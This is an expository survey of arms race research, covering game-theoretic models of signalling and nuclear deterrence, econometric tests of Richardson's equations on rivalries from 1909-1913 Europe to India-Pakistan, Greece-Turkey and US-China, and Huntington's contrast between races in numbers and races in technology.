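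It also requires leaders to follow the reasoning to the end and to expect their rivals to do the same. If they stopped after three steps in the first example, only about 5 per cent would arm. The model is better evidence that rational states can end up in a spiral than that they usually will.

### What talk can repair

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which free, unenforceable messages prevent most arms races, even though every state wants its rival to refrain from arming and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Each state announces that it is a dove or a hawk. States with the lowest costs of arming, including all the committed armers, say "dove" and then arm. Most states have higher costs, and they also say "dove" but arm only if the rival says "hawk". A small group with costs in between says "hawk". If both states say "hawk", both refrain, but if only one does, both arm.

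The states in the middle say "hawk" because they care most about matching what the rival does. This gets them into more arms races, but it removes any doubt about what the rival will do. Their honesty also helps everyone else, because it leaves a gap in the range of costs among the remaining doves, and the fear that would have spread step by step stops at that gap.

In the first example, where everyone armed without talk, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives about 15 per cent false doves, 5 per cent hawks and 80 per cent sincere doves. Both states then refrain from arming in about 64 per cent of meetings, and a sincere dove that hears "dove" still has a 16 per cent chance of facing a rival that is about to arm. If only one state in a thousand is a committed armer, both refrain in about 85 per cent of meetings. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure approaches 100 per cent as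 committed armers become rarer, but judging by these examples, they must be very rare for it to get close.

Baliga and Sjöström see the same strategies in history. Britain was a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to halt the battleship race and Germany took a hawkish line. Hitler was a false dove in 1935, when he signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Ronald Reagan spoke as a hawk and later concluded successful arms control talks. These labels are easy to attach once the outcome is known, but British leaders in 1935 knew they could not assess Hitler's strength and decided the chance was worth taking.

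### Signals that cost something

A state can also reveal its aims through what it builds. In Kydd's 1997 multi-period model, early arming can be a sign of greed. Restraint is informative only if a greedy state would have been less likely to show it. In 2000 Kydd developed this into an account of reassurance, in which a security-seeking state earns trust through concessions that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. His main example was the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders gave up a whole class of missiles and cut their forces in Eastern Europe.

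The payoffs above give a rough idea of how much a state must give up in a concession to convince its rival that it is a security seeker. Suppose the rival will arm unless the concession convinces it. A security seeker that wins trust moves from mutual arming to mutual restraint and gains c. A greedy state that wins trust arms alone and gains μ, the value it places on being ahead. If both kinds of state would lose the same amount by making the concession, only the security seeker will make it when that loss is more than μ and less than c.

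If the greedy state values superiority very highly, no such amount exists. The concession then has to be a greater loss for the greedy state than for the security seeker, for example because it involves giving up forces that are useful mainly for attack. Downs and colleagues quote an early argument of this kind from Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary. After the great powers agreed at the London Conference in the 1830s that Belgium would be neutral, he wrote that the other powers had closed off their own natural route to the French frontier, and that France should see this as proof of their "pacific spirit".

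*Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) models conflict as a series of decisions. It shows that peaceful aims on both sides guarantee peace only when both states also have complete information, including about each other's aims. It also finds that in some circumstances the absence of an arms race can trigger violence.

### Two missile stocks and the cone of deterrence

In the 2004 model, fear of a rival's arms can only lead a state to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, allow for deterrence. A tough stance provokes a tough response when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the rival more cautious. The case for deterrence is stronger with nuclear weapons because war would be so destructive.

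Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, concluded that an arms race between nuclear powers can lead to peace and that a disarming race can lead to war. In their model, each point on a plane represents the two sides' missile stocks. A simplified version, close to one in Waddell (1961), *A Strategic Force Deterrence Model*, needs only one inequality for each side.

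Let x and y be the two stocks, and let each missile fired at the other side's missiles destroy f of them on average. An attacker that wants to limit retaliation will aim at missiles first. (Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, proved that an attacker who uses both kinds of target does best to start with missiles and switch once, to cities.) If the second state fires everything it has at missiles, the first has x − fy left. Suppose it needs R missiles to do unacceptable damage in return. It deters an attack if

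x ≥ fy + R

and its rival deters an attack if y ≥ fx + R. If f is below one, the boundaries of these two conditions cross where both sides have R/(1 − f) missiles. Beyond that point lies a widening region, the cone of mutual deterrence, in which both conditions hold.

Suppose f is 0.5, retaliation by 100 missiles is unacceptable, and each side would tolerate retaliation by fewer than 40.

| Missiles on each side | Left after a first strike | Result |
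|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Either side could strike first at a tolerable cost |
| 150 | 75 | Neither side reliably deters the other |
| 300 | 150 | Each side deters the other |
| 600 | 300 | Each side deters the other by a wider margin |

Either state might therefore gain by striking first when each has 60 missiles, but not when each has 300. An arms race from 60 to 300 would remove that possibility, and a treaty that cut both arsenals from 300 to 60 would restore it.

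Improved missile accuracy weakens deterrence, but a larger stock can offset this. If better accuracy raises f to 0.8, only 60 of 300 missiles survive an attack, too few to deter, while 120 of 600 survive, which is still enough. Intriligator and Brito therefore argued that the American and Soviet buildup of the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war and insured against improvements in weapons.

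The argument fails if f is one or more, meaning that each missile can destroy at least one of the enemy's, as a missile with several warheads might. If the two sides have equal stocks, a first strike then leaves the victim with nothing, however many missiles it had. Waddell showed that large vulnerable forces create a region of mutual attack, where each side gains by striking first and building more makes the danger worse. Wolfson (1987), in *A theorem on the existence of zones of initiation and deterrence*, gave a two-state case with no zone of deterrence and found that the conditions that guarantee one become less plausible as more states join the race.

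Reaching the cone is also dangerous. If one state has 300 missiles and the other 120, the first can destroy the second's whole force without fear of retaliation. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, report that in Intriligator and Brito's account the superpowers reached the cone only around 1974, after a period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger could. An effective missile defence on one side could push them out of the cone again by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate.

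The superpowers did not fight during those earlier periods. Intriligator and Brito explained this by arguing that the United States was content with the status quo. Kugler and Zagare reply that the Soviet Union also did not attack China when China was too weak to retaliate, even though relations between the two were terrible. They suspect that leaders weigh what they might gain from a war as well as the damage they would suffer. The basic model leaves out those gains, so it implies that a state will attack whenever it can tolerate the retaliation. It also leaves out accidents, which larger arsenals might make more likely.

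Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, changed the Intriligator-Brito model's assumptions about when states attack and how a nuclear war would go. In most of his versions, an arms race was unlikely to produce a stable peace. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that a model's results depend entirely on its assumptions and granted that changing them can change the results dramatically.

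The two sides were closer on disarmament. Mayer accepted that near-total disarmament is hazardous if a state's security depends on its ability to retaliate, but he found that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. The simple version also allows such cuts. With f at 0.5, two states could each cut their missiles from 600 to 300 and still deter each other, though they would be less protected if missiles became more accurate.

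## Tests on military spending from 1909 to the present

Richardson's equations have led to far more statistical work than game-theoretic models, as Smith observes, partly because researchers can test the equations on the military budgets that governments publish. Game theorists have mostly illustrated their models with episodes from history. Richardson ran the first test of his equations himself, on the defence budgets of four countries before the First World War. The table gives their spending in millions of pounds.

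| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

The two alliances were similar in size, so Richardson assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient (k = l) and the same fatigue coefficient (α = β). Adding his two equations then gives a single equation for total spending T:

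dT/dt = (k − α)(T − T*)

where T* is the level at which the total would neither rise nor fall. If this is right, a plot of the yearly increase against the level of spending should be a straight line. Five budgets give four increases, and Richardson paired each with the average of the two budgets on either side of it. The rise of £5.6 million from 1909 to 1910, for example, goes with a level of £202 million. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* lists the other three points as 10.1 at 209.85, 23.8 at 226.8 and 50.3 at 263.85.

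The points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, a fit Richardson called "marvelously good". The positive slope means that k is larger than α, so the race is unstable. The line reaches zero at about £195 million, and the excess over that figure roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

Richardson took £195 million to be the level of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would exactly offset. In this version of his equations trade offsets threats, so the figure includes exports between the two sides. The four countries spent slightly more in 1909, £199 million, and in his account that excess started the arms race. This implies that if they had spent about 2 per cent less that year, their budgets would have shrunk instead of growing, though four data points are weak evidence for such a strong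 claim.

Total spending grew in the way the equations describe, and this fit does not depend on the final year. A line through the first three points predicts a total of about £290 million for 1913, very close to the actual £289 million.

But the total is little guide to how the alliances affected each other. Subtracting one equation from the other, instead of adding them, gives the prediction that the gap between the two sides' spending should move quickly towards a constant level. The gap instead grew by more each year, from £31 million in 1909 to £34 million, £41 million and £51 million, before falling to £44 million in 1913. A straight line explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in the total's yearly increases, but only about 6 per cent for the gap's yearly changes. Germany's budget fell slightly between 1909 and 1911, while French and Russian spending rose by 11 per cent. The German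 budget then jumped by 40 per cent in 1913. If Germany was reacting to its rivals, it did so late and in a single step. The figures also leave out Britain, which was competing with Germany at sea.

### The identification problem

Richardson's slope measures only the difference between k and α. A reaction coefficient of 1.0 and a fatigue coefficient of 0.27 would produce the same slope as coefficients of 0.8 and 0.07. The total spending of two alliances that ignored each other would also follow the same equation if each one's spending above some base level grew at a rate of 0.73 a year for domestic reasons.

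The identification problem is that mutual reaction, domestic pressure and a shared fear of a third country can all produce the same exponential growth. India, for example, sharply increased its military spending after China defeated it in 1962, and a model that included only India and Pakistan might attribute some of that increase to Pakistan.

Many later researchers have used timing to get around the problem. In a Granger causality test, they predict a country's spending from its own past spending, then check whether adding its rival's past spending improves the prediction. With a vector autoregression (VAR), they can do this for several series at once and also estimate what usually follows an unexpected increase in one of them. Neither method proves causation, because a third country's actions might affect one rival a year before the other.

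Researchers also have to make many choices that Richardson's equations leave open. These include whether to measure total spending, its share of national income or the number of weapons, how to convert currencies, how many years a reaction may take, and whether to allow for economic growth. If a test fails, Smith points out, nobody can tell whether the equations or one of these choices was wrong. A researcher who wants a particular result can also keep changing the choices until a test produces it.

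Short data series make these tests harder. According to Rattinger's *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976), a model with six observations and four explanatory variables must explain more than 99 per cent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant. Richardson's line has only one explanatory variable and fits the data closely enough to pass such a test. Lambelet's 1971 analysis of the Middle East fitted the data very well up to 1965, but many of its coefficients were not significant because the explanatory variables moved together.

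Rattinger also showed how a standard estimate can exaggerate a state's inertia. If a country's spending this year depends on last year's with a coefficient of 0.5, and half of every random disturbance carries over to the next year, the usual method will estimate the coefficient at 0.8, however many years of data it has. He thought that arms race studies could support crude conclusions about which influences mattered more, but that nobody should trust their exact numbers.

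### The United States and the Soviet Union

Statistical tests had found surprisingly little hard evidence that either Cold War superpower reacted to the other, according to a research project summary on Grantome, a database of grants. The Cold War should have been the easiest case, since the two dominant rivals watched each other closely for forty years. The problem extended beyond the superpowers. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied causality tests to twelve pairs of spending series commonly described as arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent. In the rest, they found some interaction, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require.

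Some researchers responded by looking more closely at how governments set budgets. In 1978 Charles Ostrom published what he called a reactive linkage model of American defence spending. Majeski followed in 1983 with a model in which the armed services, the president, Congress and the Department of Defense each had their own aims. Hou (2009), in *Arms Race, Military Expenditure and Economic Growth in India*, summarises a 1986 model by Ostrom and Robin Marra in which the main influences on the budget were American public opinion and new estimates of Soviet spending. If that model was right, American officials were responding to what they believed about the Soviet Union at the time, and a researcher who uses later, corrected figures for Soviet spending could easily miss the response.

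John Williams and Michael McGinnis proposed a different explanation, which they called sophisticated reaction. Each superpower may have anticipated the other's spending so well that there was no delayed response for a test to detect.

Suppose a state always wants to spend 80 per cent of what its rival will spend that year, and always forecasts the rival's budget correctly. If the rival spends 100, 110, 130 and 125, the state spends 80, 88, 104 and 100. A Granger test will not detect this strong reaction, because the rival's past budgets add no information to the state's own. The test would also find nothing if the state ignored its rival. The anticipating state's spending does move with its rival's in the same year, but a shared cause, such as a war elsewhere, could also make the two move together.

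In *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, McGinnis and Williams (1989) tested this idea with a VAR of American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and American national income. They concluded that both countries behaved approximately like single rational actors who formed accurate expectations of each other. The rivalry was also stable, absorbing a wide range of shocks. After a shock, each country's spending went through cycles, which were shorter in the United States. Richardson's original equations cannot produce cycles between two states, though versions with delayed reactions can.

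This explanation fits what is known about how closely the superpowers studied each other. But it is hard to refute with budget data because, if it is right, a strong reaction may be no easier to detect than no reaction. The weak results for the Cold War are therefore poor evidence that the superpowers ignored each other, and they do not support Richardson's coefficients either.

### India and Pakistan

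India and Pakistan have fought four wars since 1947 and provide the best statistical case for a Richardson-type arms race. Much of the evidence depends on cointegration. Military budgets tend to drift, because each starts from the previous year's and doesn't return to a fixed average. Two drifting series can look closely related just because both are rising. They are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them does not drift. For example, if India tends to spend twice as much as Pakistan, India's budget minus twice Pakistan's will stay near a constant level even while both budgets grow. When India's spending gets too far ahead, either India slows down or Pakistan catches up. Cointegration alone does not show which country adjusts or why.

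Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found almost exactly this relationship in 1999, using data for 1962 to 1996. In the long run, each extra dollar of Pakistani spending went with about two extra dollars of Indian spending. Each country's past spending also helped to predict the other's. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, repeated the analysis with revised figures and estimated two and a half dollars instead of two. When they added data up to 2003, the evidence for a long-run relationship became much weaker. They found the relationship again only when they allowed for a break in 1996, after which Indian spending rose steadily compared with Pakistan's.

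India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so preparations for the tests may have changed the relationship. Hou objects that the adjustment for the break has no theory behind it, but her study, which covers 1960 to 2007, also finds a break, in 1997. She estimates that a 1 per cent rise in Pakistan's spending goes with a rise of 0.83 to 1.00 per cent in India's (the elasticity), depending on the method. The two methods that allow for the 1997 break give an elasticity of about 0.83 before it and 0.88 after it. India spent on average 4.6 times as much as Pakistan, so the later figure amounts to about four extra dollars of Indian spending for each extra Pakistani dollar.

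Hou concludes that there was an enduring arms race and that India's response grew stronger after 1997. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. In one of the two models with a break, the slope can change in 1997 but the general level of Indian spending cannot, so a one-off increase in India's budget would also look like a stronger response. One of her other tests, taken literally, implies that neither country's spending drifts at all, which would make cointegration analysis unnecessary.

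Smith instead reads the record as a fairly stable process that seems to have broken down after 1997. The disagreement is partly about how much a relationship can change and still count as the same one. The relationship estimated from 1962 to 1996 did not correctly predict Indian spending in 2003.

Other methods give less support to the idea of mutual reaction. Hou reports that Saadet Deger and Somnath Sen, in a study of 1960 to 1985 that also allowed for economic conditions, found that Pakistan responded to India's spending but India did not respond significantly to Pakistan's. Pakistan raised its spending by about 8 per cent of India's increase the year before, or about 21 per cent in the long run because Pakistan's increases persisted. India's spending followed its national income. Deger and Sen suspected that the arms race was mostly political rhetoric.

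In 1994, Ido Oren added a measure of each country's hostile behaviour and found that, from 1947 to 1990, India and Pakistan each spent more on their militaries when the other behaved belligerently. Once he allowed for this, each country reduced its military spending when the other's rose. If so, the apparent reaction to arms was a reaction to hostility, which often rose at the same time. But Hou's own study of the demand for military spending in India, which takes account of income, politics and wars, still finds that the threat from Pakistan affects Indian spending.

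### Greece and Turkey

Researchers disagree about whether Greece and Turkey are in an arms race. Both are members of NATO, but they have come close to war several times since Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and in 1985 Greece officially identified Turkey as a principal threat. From 1960 to 2020 Greece spent an average of 3.8 per cent of its national income on its armed forces and Turkey spent 3.3 per cent. Majeski and Jones found that the two countries' spending was interdependent between 1949 and 1975, but a study covering 1958 to 1987 found no evidence of an arms race.

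Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, treated the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country devotes either a high or a low share of its income to the military each year. They estimated how likely the two countries were to move from each of the four possible combinations to every other. A country playing tit-for-tat would match its rival's choice from the previous year, but the data ruled this out for both countries. The data were consistent with each country switching between high and low shares at its own rate, whatever the other was doing.

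Both high and low spending tended to persist, and Sola and colleagues think bureaucratic and political inertia explains this better than reactions to a rival do. But their model has only two levels of spending, so if a country already spending heavily responded to its rival with a modest increase, the model would miss it.

Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found less clear-cut results in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* They found that the two countries' spending was cointegrated in some form, but not in the way Richardson's model implies. The adjustment was between the shares of national income that the two countries spent on defence, and income itself played an important part.

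*The Greek-Turkish rivalry* (Karamanis and Kechrinioti, 2023), one of the most recent studies, covers 1960 to 2020 and measures arms in four ways: annual spending, an accumulated stock of past spending that loses 15 per cent of its value each year, spending per soldier, and spending as a share of national income. On all four measures, each country's response to an unexpected increase by the other was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Unexpected changes in Turkish spending explained about 5 per cent of the error in forecasts of Greek spending ten years ahead, and unexpected changes in Greek spending explained about 8 per cent of the error for Turkey. The highest figure was 16 per cent, for the effect of Greece's accumulated stock on Turkey's, but the margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate. Splitting the period at 1974 or at 1993 made little difference to the results.

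Karamanis and Kechrinioti's method made a reaction harder to find in two ways. They used a Bayesian VAR, which combines the data with prior assumptions, and gave considerable weight to the assumption that a rival's past spending has no effect. If the reaction was weak, only sixty years of data might not be enough to overcome that assumption. They also analysed year-to-year changes, which can hide a slow adjustment between the levels of two budgets. Their results are therefore compatible with the loose long-run connection that Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith found in 2005.

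The history of the two budgets provides evidence that does not depend on these assumptions. In the late 1980s, economic stabilisation programmes limited what Greece could spend on arms, and its military budget stayed almost flat while Turkey's kept rising. Greek spending fell again after the financial crisis of 2009, but Turkey's did not. Both times, Greece held back for reasons unrelated to Turkey. If Turkey had been reacting mainly to Greek arms, its own spending should have slowed. But Turkey was fighting Kurdish insurgents for much of this time and had unstable neighbours in Iraq and Syria, so it may have had other reasons to keep spending.

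### Many countries at once

Long series exist for only a few rivalries, so some researchers use panel data, which follow many countries over a shorter period. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) tested pairs of potential adversaries separately, as a first step towards a broader comparison. Some pairs seemed to be reacting to each other, while in others each country's spending was independent of the other's.

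In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to measure how military spending as a share of national income changes with war, population, democracy and the spending of other states. On average, the effect of rivals' spending was very small and not statistically significant. The estimate implies that if a country's rivals doubled their spending, the country would increase its own share by about half of 1 per cent, for example from 3 per cent of national income to 3.016 per cent.

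The spending of the whole neighbourhood, including friendly states, had a much larger effect. In a sample that left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a country raised its share by about 1.2 per cent when its neighbours and other states that affected its security spent 10 per cent more. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith suggest that countries may imitate their neighbours' purchases or respond to the same regional dangers. In either case, two states could arm at the same time without fearing each other.

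An average close to zero could hide strong reactions in opposite directions, so they also estimated a separate response for each of 35 countries with rivals. In eight countries, spending rose significantly when rivals spent more, and in five it fell significantly. The other 22 showed no significant response. Some of these results contradict the studies of individual rivalries. Turkey's reaction was significantly positive, and Pakistan's was significantly negative. With at most sixteen years of data for each country, these estimates are very unreliable.

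Estimates of the average effect differ between studies. An earlier analysis by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman, using data from a different source, found a strong positive effect of rivals' spending. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith also found a positive effect among the poorest countries in their sample, though it was still small. They conclude that two hostile countries' budgets depend on their whole relationship and on the region around them, and that regional security agreements may work better than agreements between pairs of rivals.

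### The United States and China

There appears to be no published estimate of how strongly American and Chinese military spending respond to each other, though there are studies of related questions.

*A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China* (Gentilucci, 2020) compares each country's military spending from 1989 to 2018 with its economic growth. China's military budget grew every year, but its share of national income fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent and stayed near 2 per cent for most of the period. The American share varied more and fell from 5.5 to 3.2 per cent. Gentilucci concludes that growth in national income fully explains the rise in Chinese spending but only part of the changes in American spending. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026), a journal article that applies the same methods to the same countries and years, comes to a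 similar conclusion.

If China spent a fixed share of its income on its military, its reaction coefficient would be zero. The product kl would then also be zero, and the race would be stable in Richardson's sense however strongly the United States reacted. Both countries' spending could still rise as long as China's economy grew. American officials might easily mistake the effects of that growth for a military challenge to them.

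But Gentilucci's test does not establish that China ignores the United States, because it leaves out American spending. A government might hold its military share at 2 per cent because it thinks this is enough to keep up with its rivals. The two countries' shares have a correlation of 0.6, but this is weak evidence that either country reacts to the other, because both shares fell after the Cold War ended.

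*Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*, a 2026 report by Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities, estimates how much the United States spent on military competition with China from 2012 to 2024. The total was $3.4 trillion, or about $260 billion a year, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *US spent roughly $3.4 trillion in military competition with China* (2026). The report starts its count in 2012 because President Obama announced a shift of attention towards Asia in November 2011. Calculating a reaction coefficient from this total would also require knowing how much less the United States would have spent if China had spent less, since some of the money might have gone to other military programmes instead.

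Poor data make such an estimate difficult. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts China's military spending in 2024 at the equivalent of $471 billion, compared with about $1.3 trillion for the United States. Other estimates of China's annual spending are close to $700 billion. Much of the difference comes from how analysts count items outside the official budget and convert Chinese prices into dollars. Underestimating spending by the same proportion every year would not affect an elasticity, but an error that changes from year to year could create the appearance of a reaction that never happened or hide a real one.

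Studies of American spending over a longer period have a related difficulty. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) examines how other countries respond to unexpected changes in American military spending, but its data for Russia begin only with the end of the Soviet Union. It can therefore test how NATO allies have reacted since 1970, but not how America's main adversaries have.

### The surveys' verdict and the reply to it

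According to Smith, most surveys of this work find only limited evidence that stable equations of Richardson's type describe how military budgets interact. Dunne and Smith argue that this is to be expected in theory, because a state's reaction depends on its alliances, its technology and what it believes about its rival, so the coefficients are unlikely to stay constant for decades. They also warn against studying two countries in isolation from the wider strategic situation.

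Defenders reply that the equations were never meant to fit so exactly. Smith compares them with supply and demand curves, which economists use to organise their thinking about markets without expecting any particular curve to stay fixed. Richardson's equations can similarly help a researcher ask who is reacting to whom, how fast, and what holds each side back. Gates, Gleditsch and Shortland doubted that the model was much use for describing data but credited it with stimulating new research.

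This is a reasonable defence of the equations as a source of questions. But supply and demand models also usually predict the direction of a change correctly, for instance that a poor harvest will raise the price of wheat. Richardson's equations predict that when one rival arms more, the other will too, and studies of military spending support this in some places and periods and contradict it in others. A government therefore can't use a reaction coefficient from one rivalry to forecast another, or even rely on an old estimate for the same rivalry.

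Spending may also be the wrong measure, because a rival may respond to a new missile by building a different weapon or by moving money within an unchanged budget. Dunne and Smith suggest that researchers have concentrated on races between similar forces because these are easier to estimate, and that contests between unlike forces may be much more important.

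## Races in numbers and races in technology

British naval spending fell by about 9 per cent between 1903–04 and 1908–09, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million. During those years Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, and its contest with Germany was about to reach its height. A researcher with only the spending totals might wrongly conclude that Britain was easing off.

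Huntington (1958) used these figures in *Arms Races* to argue that races in numbers and races in technology work differently. In a quantitative race, each side builds more of the same weapon, so every round takes more money and often more men from civilian life. Governments need the public to accept this, so they stir up hostility to the rival. Eventually one country would rather end the race, by treaty or by war, than keep paying for it. Because the weapons stay the same, a lead is also hard to reverse, so a state about to fall behind has a reason to fight before that happens.

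In a qualitative race, new weapons replace old ones. A government mainly has to decide how soon to switch, and its budget may stay flat unless the government tries to keep both kinds. Each new weapon also reduces the value of the old stock, which hurts the leading country most. Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon and a qualitative one to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each with a fresh start.

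Huntington thought nobody could keep a technological lead for long. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and a weapon takes so long to go from design to mass production that the rival can find out and start its own programme. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. Rapid innovation should therefore keep rivals roughly equal, which he thought made war less likely.

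Huntington also thought that races were most dangerous in their early years, before the two sides had settled into a predictable pattern. By the dates on his list of thirteen races, the five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, and the four that faded away lasted about twenty. But war cuts a race short, so this difference would appear even if races did not become safer with time. Four of the five races that ended in war also began in 1934 and involved Nazi Germany or Japan. Two races that he described as mainly quantitative ended peacefully, one between France and Germany from 1874 to 1894 and the other between Britain and a Franco-Russian alliance from 1884 to 1904.

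### Effort when ahead, level or behind

If a new weapon can make existing ones much less useful, a state's effort may depend on how close it is to developing it. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American programme to develop defences against missiles. If it had worked, it might have made Soviet nuclear forces much less useful and left the United States dominant.

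Koubi's *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998) models how much two states spend on developing a new weapon. They spend the most when neither is ahead. If one is ahead, it outspends the other, and both spend more as the follower catches up. This is probably because when the two are level, the next success decides who leads, but it changes little when one is far behind.

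This is almost the reverse of Richardson's equation for states that react to the gap between them, in which the lagging state arms faster and the leader relaxes. If Koubi is right, a narrowing gap can intensify a race in technology even if neither side has become more frightened or hostile.

### Battleships

Britain's earlier naval race with France shows how much a new weapon can help the weaker side. France was far behind in sailing ships, so it concentrated on steam and then on ironclads, warships protected by iron armour. The table uses Huntington's figures for that race and the later one with Germany.

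| Date | Type of ship | Britain | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | France, 45 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | France, 29 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or under construction | 7 | France, 15 |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | France, 13 |
| 1908 | Older battleships | 63 | Germany, 26 |
| 1908 | Dreadnoughts authorised | 12 | Germany, 9 |

In February 1861 Britain learned that the French were building ten more ironclads, and it responded with a programme of nine. Britain then regained the lead through its greater industrial strength.

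For most of the nineteenth century, British policy was to avoid introducing any ship that would make its own fleet obsolete, and to catch up quickly if another navy introduced one. Sir John Fisher reversed this in 1904 when he proposed a battleship armed entirely with big guns. Many people in Britain thought this would make much of their own navy obsolete, and many Germans welcomed the chance to start again. But the United States authorised two similar ships in 1905 and Germany was moving in the same direction, so Britain could choose whether to lead the change but could not prevent it.

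After the Dreadnought, the contest became a race in numbers again, and Britain won it. Germany came closest in 1911, when it had 64 per cent of Britain's strength in the new ships. Soon afterwards Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German naval programme, accepted a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favour. The Dreadnought, a single innovation, had narrowed Britain's lead but had not brought equality. Huntington argued that Britain could not have established so clear a lead if Germany had introduced a still better ship in 1909.

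Britain and Germany watched each other closely, but neither predicted the other's response well. Under its two-power standard, Britain had kept pace with the combined French and Russian navies for twenty years. Tirpitz planned a fleet smaller than the Royal Navy but able to damage it enough to leave it vulnerable to those two countries. German shipbuilding drove Britain towards France and Russia, which ruined the plan.

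In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was secretly building ships faster than it had announced, and authorised four extra Dreadnoughts. The suspicion was wrong, so comparing the two fleets' actual sizes would not explain Britain's decision. The timing fits Koubi's model fairly well, since Britain made this extra effort when it feared that Germany was catching up, and the race slackened once the British lead was secure.

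Between 1905 and 1912, Britain made nearly all the proposals for a naval agreement. Baliga and Sjöström see the British attempt of 1912 as sincere restraint, but German officials thought Britain wanted to stop the race when its lead was greatest.

### Armies

In the winter of 1911–12 Germany decided to prioritise its army over its navy. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, argues that the land race influenced the outbreak of war more directly than the naval race did. Military spending by Europe's six great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and most of the increase went to their armies. Equipment probably accounted for less than a quarter of continental army budgets. The land race was a race in numbers, because governments were mainly competing to train more men and mobilise them faster.

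The land arms race before the First World War began with Russia's reorganisation of its army in 1910. Russian planners wanted to be able to fight in any direction and moved some of their peacetime forces back from the western border, but officials in Berlin and Vienna paid more attention to Russia's new ability to mobilise faster. A confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911 led Germany to pass an army law in 1912. War in the Balkans then prompted Austria-Hungary to expand its army and Germany to pass another law in 1913. France responded to that law by extending military service from two years to three, and Russia gave final approval to a large four-year expansion in July 1914.

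This sequence helps explain why German spending fitted Richardson's equations so badly. The jump in Germany's 1913 budget followed a political crisis and a new law. The government was reacting to its rivals, but it was not responding steadily to what they had spent the year before.

Domestic politics had limited the growth of the armies for most of the previous decade. The German War Ministry resisted expansion partly because it feared that a larger army would be less reliable against unrest at home. Governments in both Austria and Hungary blocked increases, partly because of the cost. Arms manufacturers were too weak to force the new laws through by themselves, and even Germany's 1913 law fell short of what the German Defence League, a lobby with 360,000 affiliated members, had wanted. The international crises inflamed nationalism and weakened opposition to expansion. Stevenson thinks action–reaction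 explains little on its own, because it doesn't account for why a race starts, but he finds that it fits this race better than technology or domestic pressure does.

The two main rivals also misjudged each other's strength. According to Huntington, in 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Their estimates of other countries' armies agreed, which suggests that the problem was bias rather than poor intelligence. Huntington thought armed services inevitably exaggerate an opponent's strength.

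By 1914 German generals believed their army was relatively strong but would not remain so. Two thirds of the French soldiers under arms were new conscripts, but France would soon benefit from its reforms. By 1917 or 1918 Russia would be able to move its troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Germany had already needed a one-off wealth tax to pay for its 1913 law and would struggle to afford another round. This resembles Huntington's account of why races in numbers are dangerous.

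But Stevenson finds a similar fear before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, after a race that also involved new weapons. France had issued a million modern rifles, and Prussia had bought new steel artillery. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, thought Prussia should fight before France modernised its weapons and trained more men. In both cases the danger came from an expected shift in the balance of power, which either kind of race can produce.

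### Missiles

The nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union moved quickly from one technology to the next. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes that decade's inflated forecasts to analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders would make the same choices as Americans. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

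American intelligence then made the opposite mistake. In 1964 it judged that the Soviet Union did not intend to match the number of American missiles and bombers, but a huge Soviet buildup followed.

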